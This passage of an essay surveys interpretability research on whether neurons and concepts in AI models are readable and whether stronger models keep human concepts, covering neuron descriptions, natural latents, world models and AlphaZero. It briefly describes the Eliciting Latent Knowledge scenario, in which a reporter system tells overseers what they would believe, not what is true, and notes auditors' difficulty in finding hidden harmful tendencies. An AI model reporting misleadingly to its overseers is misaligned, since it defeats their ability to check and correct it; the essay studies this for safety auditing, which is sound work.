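
They first asked how many of the chosen experts' neurons matter for a given token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of these neurons' activations to zero for each token raised the model's loss (its average prediction error) by only 2.9%. Researchers can therefore concentrate on strong activations, which are also the easiest to describe.

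Next, Tigges and colleagues traced which other components activate each neuron and which use its output, and grouped the neuron's activity by function into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. They accept that some neurons have unrelated functions. In one case, a neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in three ways:

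- A second model used the description to tell whether a passage would activate the neuron. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- The second model predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these predictions in place of the real activations repaired 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off, as a share of the most that such a repair could achieve.
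- The description helped to produce new text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

These are much better tests than asking whether a neuron's top examples look alike. The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because a passage about Colorado is easy to tell from random text and would be harder to tell from a passage about Utah. The token-by-token test is more convincing, but it covers only strong activations. The paper studies only one model, so it cannot show whether neurons become easier to describe as models grow.

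Researchers outside Goodfire have reached some similar conclusions. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a project for Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to a language model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

One neuron in a Llama model promotes the name "John" both in a question about the author of the fourth Gospel and in one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. The questions have little in common, so the neuron seems to have no clear role to anyone who studies only what activates it. An automated description of its activity did not mention "John", but its effect on the output is easy to describe.

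### Objections to the optimistic reading

Several researchers think the essay promises too much, including three whom *Media Monitor* paraphrases. Christopher Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objects that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda finds the work interesting but does not think it significantly changes the outlook for interpretability. Cammarata agrees that some readers have taken the claims too far.

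The companion paper answers part of Potts's objection because it tests descriptions by prediction, but that answer depends on the text used in the tests. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), a forum post by testingthewaters, argues that safety researchers most need explanations that hold in unfamiliar situations. It suggests testing neuron descriptions on nonsense, on patterns that a model has to learn within the prompt, and on prompts designed to get around its safeguards. As a minimum standard, it proposes that an explanation of a neuron should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt alone does.

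testingthewaters offers no measurements, but the concern has a basis in earlier research. Shone and Dunlap cite a 2021 study which found that explanations of neurons change with the dataset. A neuron with a common mode and a rare one may get a perfect score on ordinary text and fail on exactly the unusual inputs that interest an auditor. The JavaScript neuron is a more encouraging case, since Dravid and colleagues found it in one collection of text and tested it on another, but both collections contained ordinary code.

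Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the answer. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, which Anthropic has backed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during the talks, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four organisations that will assess OpenAI's models from inside the company.

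A company that sells interpretability benefits if people believe models are readable, although this doesn't make the results wrong. Because Anthropic supports Goodfire, Shone and Dunlap's project is also not a fully independent check.

### More neurons per token

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026) compared 23 open models ranging from 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The group took the 2.9% rise in loss from the Goodfire paper as a fixed limit and measured how many neurons each model has to keep active per token to stay within it.

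The share of neurons needed for each token fell as models grew in all four families of dense models, which have no separate experts. In Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed rose about 20-fold.

| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
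| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The fixed limit may exaggerate this growth. Larger models usually start with a lower loss, so a 2.9% rise allows them less additional error in absolute terms. A better method than keeping the strongest activations might also need fewer neurons at every model size. Neither effect seems likely to reverse a 20-fold increase.

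inneratom-ai also questions how sparse the Goodfire model really is. Tigges and colleagues left one group of neurons, which is active for every token, out of their cuts. Once those neurons count, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the active neurons together brings the requirement down to 12%.

Some of the apparent selectivity of expert neurons may also come from the router. If the router sends mostly legal text to one expert, that expert's neurons will seem to specialise in law. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective only on the tokens that the router sent them, and they looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method sorted the same tokens. The group has not yet run this test on the Goodfire model, where the choice of expert depends less on the token.

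The study measures sparsity, not readability, so it does not contradict the claim that 90% of neuron poles have one main job. The group plans to test that claim separately.

### Readable parts and a readable whole

Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% can both be roughly right because they measure different things. A person might know what nearly every neuron mainly does and still be unable to say how the model produced an answer, since that depends on how thousands of neurons act together. Cammarata leaves open how much such combinations matter. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a researcher may be able to follow how the model recalls it, but this takes more work than reading one neuron.

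As a model grows, its predictions can become harder to read even if its average neuron does not. Suppose that people fail to understand 2% of neurons at every model size, the low end of Cammarata's estimate for Qwen3-32B. If that rate also holds for the neurons that the Gemma 3 models need for each token, people would fail to understand about 280 of those neurons in the smallest model and about 5,700 in the largest, 20 times as many.

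Understanding shared neurons might also explain less of each prediction as models grow. At an exponent of 0.6, a 36-fold increase in neurons multiplies the number of Rosetta neurons by about 8.6, while the number of neurons Gemma 3 needs per token grew by a factor of 20.5. These figures come from different models, so the comparison is rough.

How much this matters depends on what an auditor wants to know. An auditor looking for a known danger, such as a representation of lying, may only need to find and test a few readable parts, and a larger model with cleaner neurons could make this easier. To show that a model has no hidden harmful tendency, the auditor would have to account for nearly everything the model computes, including rare modes and neurons that nobody understands. AI agents like those that wrote the Goodfire descriptions could do much of this work, but people would then have to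 trust the agents' account of the whole model.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that their team shifted from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to work on specific safety problems. Many of those problems may require only the relevant parts of a model to be readable.

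## Shared world or shared human data

Almost all the models compared so far learned from pictures people took or text people wrote. Their representations may converge because this data describes one world, or because people produced all of it. Premise 4, that the causes of convergence persist in models beyond human level, is much more likely to hold if the shared world is the main cause, because later models may not learn from human data.

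A shared world and shared human data can both affect the same category. Models trained on anglers' photographs of tench share concepts for the angler as well as the fish, but an underwater camera would record only the fish.

### What each explanation predicts

To separate the two explanations, researchers can change the source of the data and keep the subject the same.

| How the new model learns | If the world causes similarity | If human data cause it |
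|---|---|---|
| From other data, such as pictures from automatic cameras | Similarity to today's models stays high | Similarity falls, most of all for concepts that depend on what people choose to photograph |
| Through other sensors, such as sonar | Similarity is high for whatever both kinds of sensor detect | Similarity is low unless people selected and labelled the recordings |
| By trial and error | Similarity is high for things that help it predict the results of its actions | The model forms concepts that suit its own actions and rewards |

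A model can only represent what its data contain, so neither explanation predicts that a sonar model will represent colour. Comparisons are useful only for properties that appear in both models' data, such as an animal's shape.

The training method is a third possible cause. Ziyin and Chuang explain a proof about deep linear networks, a simplified type that can only mix and rescale its inputs. It shows that two such networks with different sizes and training data learn the same representation up to a rotation. Most of the equally good solutions don't match, so the match comes from stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure. The proof also suggests at least six ways the match can break down. Real networks are not linear, but the result means that similarity between networks trained on different data isn't enough to show that the world caused it. A good test would vary the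 design and training method too.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, has developed the most detailed case for the world as the cause. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, divides the hypothesis into three claims:

- **Abstractability.** For most physical systems, a short summary contains everything that matters far away from the system.
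- **Human-compatibility.** These summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
- **Convergence.** Many kinds of mind will learn and use roughly the same summaries.

A gear contains a vast number of atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox requires only the gear's angle of rotation. Similarly, when balls bounce around in a box without losing energy, each collision magnifies any small uncertainty about their positions, so an early measurement of those positions eventually becomes useless for prediction. Only the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box remain useful, because they stay the same.

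Wentworth regards the first two claims as empirical and the third as more mathematical. Researchers would test them by simulating a realistic system in detail, calculating what information reaches its distant parts, and checking whether people recognise the resulting summaries. They would then train various networks on the same system and look for the same summaries inside them. The tools for this did not exist in 2021. Wentworth's long-term aim was a tool, like a thermometer for abstractions, that would find the natural concepts in any environment.

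### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give the hypothesis a mathematical core. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain its observations but does not observe directly. A latent is natural if it meets two conditions:

1. **Mediation.** Once you know the latent, the separate parts of the data tell you nothing more about each other.
2. **Redundancy.** You can work out the latent from any one part alone.

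Suppose a bag contains two coins. One lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Someone draws a coin at random and flips it several times, then the same number of times again. The two batches are the parts of the data, and the latent is which coin was drawn.

Mediation holds exactly, because once you know which coin it is, the first batch doesn't help you predict the second. If you don't know, a first batch of mostly heads makes you expect heads in the second. Redundancy holds only approximately, because an unlucky batch can suggest the wrong coin. Before any flips, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about which coin it is. The table shows how much remains on average after one batch.

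| Flips in the batch | Uncertainty left about the coin |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 bits |
| 3 | 0.14 bits |
| 5 | 0.043 bits |
| 10 | 0.0027 bits |

With ten flips in each batch, the identity of the coin is very nearly a natural latent. A complete record of the first batch satisfies mediation, since someone who has it can learn nothing more about that batch from the second. But the record is not a natural latent because it fails redundancy, as the second batch does not reveal the exact order of heads and tails in the first.

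Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if each observation alone determines the value of some shared quantity and the two are independent given that value. For example, a parent's height and a child's height are correlated, but no quantity you could determine from either height alone accounts for the correlation. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is close to an exact natural latent. You can estimate it precisely from any moderately large chunk of the gas, and given the temperature, the detailed motions in distant chunks are almost independent.

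### What the theorem guarantees

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe the same two parts of the world. It assumes that they assign the same probability to every possible combination of observations, and that each uses a latent that satisfies mediation. Alice does not know which latent Bob uses. The theorem is that she can be certain her latent is a function of his if and only if hers is natural.

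The first half of the proof starts with a latent that Alice can work out from either batch, which makes it part of what the two batches have in common. Bob's latent accounts for everything they have in common, so it must determine Alice's. For the other half, suppose Bob's latent is a complete record of the first batch, which the assumptions allow. Alice's latent can be a function of that record only if she can work it out from the first batch alone. Bob could equally have recorded the second batch, so she must be able to work out her latent from either batch alone, which is the redundancy condition.

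The result also holds when the latents meet the conditions only approximately. The uncertainty about Alice's latent, given Bob's, is at most the error in mediation plus twice the error in redundancy. With ten-flip batches, this bound is about 0.005 bits. Wentworth and Lorell work through a harder case where the coin's bias could be anything from 0 to 1 and each batch has 1,000 flips. Knowing one batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about whether the other had mostly heads or mostly tails, nearly all of it from coins close to fair. The theorem then implies that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority result.

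This guarantee is weaker than readability. If Bob's latent is the record of the first batch, Alice can recover the coin from it by counting heads, but nothing in Bob's model represents the coin. In a real network, the function that recovers a human concept could be so complicated that no interpretability tool would find it. Wentworth and Lorell still expect many systems to represent natural latents more directly. A natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, which suits a system with limited capacity. It is also the largest variable that satisfies redundancy, which suits a system that cannot rely on any single input. Wentworth and Lorell offer this as an intuition, without proof.

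The guarantee also applies in only one direction. If Alice is a person and Bob is an AI system, her natural concepts are guaranteed to be recoverable from the system's latents, but she is guaranteed to be able to express those latents in her own terms only if they are natural too. An auditor could therefore be sure that a model's latents contain the information for some human concept and still not know what else they contain.

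### When predictions differ

The theorem's assumption that Alice and Bob make the same predictions is the most problematic one for Premise 4. A model beyond human level in some field usually predicts better than people do there, so the theorem does not apply to the field where it would be most useful.

A reader of the online version of *Natural Latents* suggested that the result might still apply where the model is only slightly better. The authors replied that the theorems are not always robust when predictions only roughly agree. They also warned that anyone who tries to apply the work directly to language models is probably very confused.

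*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows that two agents can make approximately the same predictions but have very different natural latents. Suppose a cable carries a million random bits. One agent is almost certain that the cable delivers them perfectly, and the other is almost certain that it delivers pure noise. Each gives the other's theory a probability of about 1 in 2⁵⁰, so by the usual measure their predictions differ by only about 50 bits. But the first agent's natural latent is the whole million-bit message, while the second agent's is empty.

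People rarely disagree in such an artificial way, and one reader objected that a sensible agent would keep both theories in mind, each with its own concepts. The post partly addresses the problem by proving that, for one way of constructing the latents, there is a limit on how much the two agents can disagree about what each latent value implies for the observations. The limit gets looser with more observed variables.

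Another technical gap has since closed. Redundancy has a looser version that lets a latent include irrelevant noise. For example, the latent could combine the identity of the coin with a random number that nobody records. Wentworth and Lorell wanted to show that whenever a loose latent exists, a strict one also exists, with an error at most a constant multiple of the loose one's. Their 2025 proof, with a constant of 9, contained a fatal flaw. Lorell (2026), in *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*, gives a new proof, written with the help of language models and checked by the proof assistant Lean. Its constant was 1,771, which other contributors soon lowered to 96. With a constant of 96, a total error of 0.01 bits in the loose latent guarantees only that the strict one has an error below about 1 bit, though numerical tests suggest that the true constant is close to 2.

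*A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural* (2026) discusses another such theory, Condensation, which sets out different conditions from Wentworth's under which two agents will use the same latent variables.

### Are human concepts natural?

The theorem applies only to concepts that are natural latents. How many human concepts meet that condition, and how common natural latents are in the world, are empirical questions. Examples like temperature and coins are favourable cases.

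Commenters on the 2021 post *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* raised some good objections. One is that human cultures differ in their concepts even though human brains are nearly identical. Some ancient cultures had no concept of zero, and people today may similarly lack concepts that a stronger AI would find obvious. Another commenter described traditional Polynesian navigators, who sail between two islands by tracking how a third would move relative to the stars. Some anthropologists mistook the third island for an emergency refuge, but it is sometimes imaginary.

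Wentworth replied that minds need not use every natural abstraction. People on a tropical island may never need a concept of snow. He claims that natural abstractions are discrete, so two people who both have an intuitive concept of snow cannot have slightly different ones. This would explain how a child can learn a word from a handful of examples. The defence is reasonable, but Premise 4 requires more, because a model with different goals could use only natural abstractions and still share few of them with us.

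Naturalness probably also varies between concepts. One commenter pointed out that "tree" depends mostly on trees, while "justice" may depend on human instincts and the history that produced them. The commenter also noted that when a full summary is too large to handle, what an agent leaves out depends on what it values. The concepts that matter most to an auditor, such as lying or harm, seem closer to "justice" than to "tree". But a model that deals with people has to predict them, and human ideas of justice affect what people do, so an otherwise arbitrary concept can become worth learning because influential agents use it.

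### The case for human data

Those who favour the shared-data explanation accept that models are converging, but argue that they are converging on the statistics of the human-scale world as people record it. They also argue that models trained on other kinds of data would learn different representations. Realists, who think models are discovering the structure of the world, have a reply to each of the argument's three main premises.

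The first premise is that today's datasets have a common source. Web text, Wikipedia, ImageNet and public code are all samples of what people put on the internet. A vision model learns about cars from pictures people chose to take, and a language model learns about them from what people chose to write. The two models would agree about cars even if their concept of a car mainly reflected human interests.

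A realist can reply that people write about cars and photograph them because there are cars. Human interests affect how often things appear in the data, but not whether wheels are round or wolves look like dogs. The colour study by Huh and colleagues and the match between networks and monkeys' visual cortex both partly support this reply. However, the pixels in the colour study came from human photographs, and monkeys have eyes and lives much like ours. Labels alone are unlikely to explain the convergence, given this evidence, but a mind with other senses could still represent the world differently.

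According to the second premise, collecting more varied data does not remove the human influence. Cameras record the narrow band of light that human eyes can see. Medical scans come labeled with the diagnostic categories of human medicine. Databases of protein structures contain what X-ray crystallography and electron microscopy can measure. Even discoveries far from everyday experience depend on earlier theory. For example, physicists built the Large Hadron Collider partly to look for the Higgs boson and chose its energies and analyses accordingly. A model trained on all these data would know much more about the world, but only about the parts that people had already decided to measure.

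Humans choose what to measure, but that choice doesn't determine the result. The Large Hadron Collider, for example, might have found no Higgs boson. Instruments also detect things well beyond the reach of our senses, and when instruments that work on different principles agree, the best explanation is usually that they detect the same thing. I find this a convincing defence of the measurements, but it doesn't show that they cover everything a model could learn about. A model that designed its own instruments could find structure where nobody has looked, and its concepts for that structure would have no human counterparts.

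The third premise comes from physics. Huh and colleagues expect models to approach one representation of reality, which assumes that descriptions of the world at different scales fit together. These descriptions often do not fit together smoothly. Mathematicians had to rewrite Newton's theory of gravity in geometric form to define precisely how general relativity turns into it. The theory of light rays predicts infinite brightness along the curved line of light inside a coffee cup, and near that line physicists need concepts that belong neither to the ray theory nor to a simple wave description. If physics is a patchwork of such descriptions, models trained on data from different scales may settle on different concepts, and adding data from more scales would not necessarily merge those concepts.

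This is a serious objection to the idea of a single endpoint, but less of a problem for the natural abstraction hypothesis. Wentworth's argument requires good summaries at each scale, but they do not all have to follow from one theory, and any capable learner might find the same patchwork of summaries. Critics point out that temperature has no single basis in microscopic physics, since it applies both to a gas of molecules and to radiation. A realist can count this in favour of the hypothesis, because the same summary is useful for two systems with completely different parts.

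The critics have a better point about entropy, the standard measure of disorder. Calculating it in classical physics requires grouping the detailed states of a gas into cells, and the physics of the particles does not determine how to group them. A realist can answer that only a few groupings give useful predictions. But which predictions are useful depends on what an agent can measure and wants to know, so the choice of grouping still depends partly on the observer.

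### The link to scientific realism

Philosophers of science have had a similar argument about human theories. Convergent realism, which Hilary Putnam and Richard Boyd defended, holds that a world exists independently of our minds, that successful theories describe it approximately, and that science gets closer to the truth over time. The Platonic hypothesis makes a similar claim about neural networks. If successive scientific theories keep the useful concepts of earlier ones, that is some reason to expect a stronger model to keep human concepts.

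The history of science gives partial support. Galileo held that falling bodies near the ground accelerate at a constant rate. In Newton's theory, gravity weakens with height, but it is only about 0.3% weaker at an altitude of 10 kilometres. So Galileo's law is strictly false, but anyone who knows Newton's theory can recover it as an approximation. Mass is a harder case. Newton's concept of mass and the one in relativity agree closely for slow, everyday objects. But in Newton's physics the mass of a whole is the sum of the masses of its parts, and in relativity it generally is not. The philosophers Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend took such changes to mean that later theories use the same words for different concepts.

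Wentworth and Lorell's theorem makes the optimistic view more precise. If an old theory correctly predicted two parts of the world and used a natural latent to connect them, any later theory that explains the connection must contain that latent in some form. A much stronger model's concepts might then relate to ours as relativity does to Newtonian physics. Our concepts would survive in the model as approximations wherever our predictions were already good, but we might still have to learn its new concepts from scratch, as physicists did with relativity.

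### Human choices about which systems to build

Huh and colleagues suggest that models may also be similar because of how they are built, rather than what data they are trained on. Researchers often try to build systems that reason and perform like people, so models could come to resemble us even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. The available hardware also favours some designs over others regardless of their merits, which would make successful models more alike.

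A realist can answer that researchers mostly select models by performance. Few check how a network represents a wolf before they release it, so agreement on such details needs another cause. But the performance tests consist mainly of things that people can do and care about, which weakens this answer.

Huh and colleagues also limit their hypothesis to systems that perform well on many tasks. A program that predicts the structure of proteins and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little in common, and a specialised system may do best with shortcuts that do not reflect reality. They add that such shortcuts could become more important if energy and computing power run short. They had not yet seen the same level of convergence in robotics, which has no standard way to represent the state of the world. Robotics data is also less varied because the equipment is slow and expensive.

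Realists reply that the most capable future systems will probably be general. They may be right, but restricting the hypothesis to general systems makes it harder to test. If two specialised models have different representations, a supporter can say that their tasks were too narrow, and researchers would need an independent measure of task breadth to show otherwise.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* argues that similarity between representations, whatever its source, cannot by itself support strong metaphysical conclusions. Two clocks can agree because someone set one by the other, and both can be wrong. Realists usually respond that models that merely shared errors would fail on new cases, and today's models often succeed on them. This success shows that the models have captured something real about those cases, but it doesn't rule out other representations that would have worked as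 well.

### Tasks and the variables they require

Two theoretical results help show when the world would make learners develop similar representations. In *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning*, Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024) consider a system that receives noisy readings of some hidden variables and must answer many yes-or-no questions about those variables.

Suppose the hidden variables are a ship's two coordinates, and each question asks which side of a given line the ship is on. The optimal answer is a probability. An answer of 84% means that the best estimate of the ship's position is about one standard deviation from the line, where the standard deviation measures the remaining uncertainty. The distances from two crossing lines are enough to determine that estimate. Any system that answers both questions optimally must therefore contain an estimate of the ship's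 position, whatever its design. Without noise, every answer would be 0% or 100%, and the distances could not be worked out from the answers.

Vafidis and colleagues prove this for any number of variables, if there are at least as many questions as variables and the questions cover every direction. They also trained several types of network, including small transformers, and found the expected representations.

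This is a good argument that a system must represent real quantities to do many tasks well, but the tasks determine which quantities. If every line runs from north to south, the answers depend only on the ship's longitude, so the network doesn't have to represent its latitude. The researchers chose both the variables and the questions in these experiments. A general model trained on human tasks would likewise learn the quantities those tasks depend on, and a later model trained on other tasks might need different ones.

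Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, asks whether two systems must have similar internal states if they make nearly the same predictions about the results of every sequence of actions. This question is closer to learning by trial and error. A transducer is a simple mathematical model of such a system, with hidden states, actions as inputs and observations as outputs. One example alternates between 0 and 1 when the action is "continue" and pauses when it is "stay". It needs only two hidden states, but a version with four can behave identically, and merging the four states in pairs gives the two-state version.

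Cifuentes proves that, for ordinary transducers, a set of predictions does not always have a smallest version of this kind that all others contain. Some simple sets of predictions have several implementations that cannot be mapped onto one another, even approximately. A smallest version does always exist for two restricted types. In the first, called predictive, the last state, action and observation determine the next state. In the second, the states are vectors that change by linear maps. For both types, if two systems make similar predictions, their smallest versions also have similar structures, under some further conditions.

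Good predictions therefore don't guarantee a shared structure. Cifuentes suspects that neural networks tend to use linear transducers, because their activations are vectors, but no experiment has yet found any inside them. Even if networks do use them, a shared structure is guaranteed only if each network uses something close to the smallest version.

### World models

*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that learn from actions and their results. These networks, called world models, predict what a simulated robot will see next from what it has seen and what it does. The five environments involve tasks such as navigating a maze, pushing an object and moving a rope.

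In each model, an existing vision network, kept fixed, encodes each image as vectors, and a predictor learns from scratch to forecast the next vectors. Li and colleagues varied the encoder and used the same six-layer transformer as the predictor. They compared the predictors' activations by nearest neighbours, using the model with the smallest DINOv2 encoder as the reference because it planned best overall.

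The models with larger DINOv2 encoders were similar to the reference from the start. Those with SigLIP or MAE encoders, which were trained in quite different ways, became more similar to it in most environments over ten rounds of training. The model with ResNet, a convolutional network, showed no clear convergence.

The predictors did not simply inherit this similarity from their encoders. After one round of training, the predictors were in most cases less similar to one another than the encoders were. They then often became more alike, although they did not generally become more like their own encoders. Li and colleagues conclude that learning to predict the same environment pushes models toward a shared structure. They also report that, for several pairs of predictors, small trained adapters could join layers from the two with only a limited loss of planning ability.

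They attribute the ResNet result to its different architecture. Poor performance could also explain it, since the ResNet model pushed the object successfully in only 26% of attempts, compared with 90% for the reference. But in the maze it did slightly better than the three models with larger DINOv2 encoders (76% compared with 72% to 74%) and was still the least similar. So design probably matters, which counts against the view that the environment alone determines the representation.

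This experiment removes less human influence than it seems to. The predictors' task was to forecast the outputs of encoders that had already learned from images people collected. People also designed the environments, the tasks and the single predictor design that all the models use. Both explanations predict convergence under these conditions. A better test would train models of different designs from raw sensor readings, each on its own exploration of the same environment.

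### Scientific models and changes of data

Models of molecules, materials and proteins learn from measurements or physical calculations, so captions and the framing of photographs cannot explain any similarity between them. A strong test would train two models on different collections of molecules, one reading each molecule as a string of symbols and the other receiving the positions of its atoms, and then compare how they represent molecules that neither had seen. If the representations were similar, the most likely common cause would be chemistry, although people would still have chosen the molecules, the instruments and the properties to predict. Disagreement would be less informative than agreement, because Huh and colleagues exempt specialised systems like these from their hypothesis.

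Programs that search for equations have rediscovered Newtonian mechanics from recordings of motion, and neural networks have identified conserved quantities without instructions to look for them. These results fit Wentworth's account, in which conserved quantities are exactly what survives as a useful summary. They are also weak evidence of readability, since physicists recognised them. But researchers chose systems with simple laws that they mostly knew already, and rediscovering a law does not show that separate networks represent it in the same way.

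The simplest way to isolate the effect of training data is to change the data while keeping the network's design fixed. Two studies from earlier sections come close to this. In Lenc and Vedaldi's stitching experiment, changing the training data mattered most in the deeper layers. In Mahner and colleagues' comparison, training only on faces made a network's dimensions less universal. Both results favour the shared-data explanation, though a realist can say that each network was trained on too little of the world.

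| Comparison | Human influence it removes | Human influence that remains |
|---|---|---|
| One design, different photographs | The shared set of pictures | Choice of subjects, framing and labels |
| World models of simulated robots | Captions and labels while the predictor learns | Images behind the encoders, the environments and the tasks |
| Scientific models | Captions and photographic framing | Choice of samples, instruments and properties to predict |
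| Networks that learn modular addition | All records of human life | The task and the network's design |

The last row shows the clearest case of convergence without human data, on a task with an exact mathematical structure. The evidence for everyday objects comes from models with much more human influence, and the evidence for concepts such as lying or harm comes almost entirely from text that people wrote. Premise 4 is therefore best supported for basic mathematical and physical structure, and least supported for the concepts an auditor would most want to find.

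## Models that know things people do not

Premise 4 concerns models beyond human level, but nearly all the evidence so far comes from models below it. Extrapolating is risky because a human concept may help a model improve up to a point and then hinder further improvement.

Suppose doctors predict which patients will get worse by checking for fever, and they are right 70% of the time. A network trained on the same task will probably come to represent something like fever as it approaches 70% accuracy. If predicting from the cause of the illness is right 90% of the time, a stronger network has to represent causes to match that. It may then use fever only as an intermediate step, or stop representing it. A researcher who had watched the network become more readable up to 70% would have seen no sign that this change was coming. Olah's curve, which peaks near human level, is a forecast that this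 will happen widely.

### Why a stronger model might use other concepts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, states this worry most bluntly in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster. He calls an AI's thinking "utterly alien on a staggering scale", and thought this was probably already true of GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Researchers have since found readable features in language models, which counts against that claim but doesn't settle what stronger models will be like. Yudkowsky grants that people could solve all these problems with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but he fears they will have neither.

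*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, makes the problem more precise with a hypothetical example. A powerful model predicts what a camera will show in a vault built to hold a diamond, and people want to know whether the diamond is still there. They train a second system, called a reporter, to answer questions from the first model's activations. The reporter could learn to translate what the model represents about the diamond, or it could learn to give the answer that a person watching the video would believe. If a thief puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera, the first kind of reporter would answer that the diamond is gone, and the second would answer that it is safe. Both kinds give the same answers whenever people can check, so training on those answers doesn't determine which kind people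 get.

Translation is hardest if the model has no concept of a diamond. If it predicts the video from something like the motions of particles, the reporter must work out which of those motions amount to a diamond being in the vault. That may take a much more complicated computation than imitating a person, so training may favour imitation.

Del Rivo's essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* discusses which concepts are likely to change and describes three pressures toward unfamiliar ones. First, there may be many equally good ways to divide up the world, and people use only one. Second, some unfamiliar concepts may be more useful than ours. Third, the world's basic structure may be very different from our description of it, in which case a more accurate model will move away from our concepts. Inventing and using new concepts takes computing power, and familiar ones can be enough, as when aiming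 a cannon without quantum mechanics. But this matters less as systems get stronger, and a new concept can also make a hard problem easy.

Del Rivo expects these pressures to affect some concepts far more than others. Everyday perceptual concepts should be fairly stable, because the features people use to recognise dogs may be about the best there are. Physics has changed far more since ancient Greece than the concept of a dog has. Theoretical concepts in mathematics and physics will probably change a great deal. Specialised concepts that people invent for a purpose, such as a pawn in chess, probably will too, because an advanced system will have purposes of its own for which nobody has made concepts.

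This division is more plausible than the claim that everything will become alien, but it is not very reassuring about lying or harm. Although people recognise many lies easily, as they do dogs, a model that predicts people better than we do might have a theory of human behaviour in which lying is a crude category, much as fever is for a doctor who knows the cause.

Others are more hopeful. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, many human concepts will remain useful at any level of ability. People may also be able to find concepts in a model that they don't already know. The forum post *Unsupervised methods for concept discovery in AlphaZero* cites researcher Collin Burns's argument that methods that search a model's activations without human labels should keep working on superhuman systems. Chess is a good place to test both ideas because programs have played it better than people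 for decades.

### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure then uses the network to explore possible continuations. The network started with random weights and was never trained on human games, so any human concepts in it can't have come from human records.

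McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for such concepts in four steps.

1. They took positions from 100,000 human games and calculated the value of each concept in each position. A concept was any formula that gives a number, such as 1 if the player has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Many formulas came from Stockfish 8, a chess engine whose programmers had written down how to score things like king safety. The researchers added 116 of their own.
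2. They trained a probe, which predicts a concept's value from a weighted sum of the activations in one layer. A penalty kept most of the weights at zero, so that the probe could do little computation of its own.
3. They tested the probe on 30,000 other positions.
4. They repeated this for every layer and for many points in AlphaZero's training.

For concepts with a range of values, the score is r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always guesses the average. If three positions have true values of −2, 0 and 2 and the probe predicts −1, 0 and 1, the squared errors add up to 2. Always guessing the average, 0, would give 8, so r² is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75.

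Many concepts were barely detectable for about the first 32,000 of the million training steps, then became much easier to predict. For Stockfish's overall assessment of a position, r² exceeded 0.75 in the middle layers from about 64,000 steps, according to the longer preprint by McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021). The network also contained information about whether the opponent could give checkmate on the next move. When the researchers predicted AlphaZero's own assessments from the number of each piece on the board, the weight for each piece settled close to the value chess books give.

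This is strong evidence that human-like concepts do not have to come from human records. It is weaker evidence about the world in general, because people invented the pieces and the rules, and any good player has to notice when a queen is under attack.

### Concepts that fade as play improves

McGrath and colleagues followed one system from random play to superhuman strength, so their study is also a direct test of whether human concepts fade. Most did not fade but became easier to predict over roughly the first ten layers, then stayed about level through the rest of the network.

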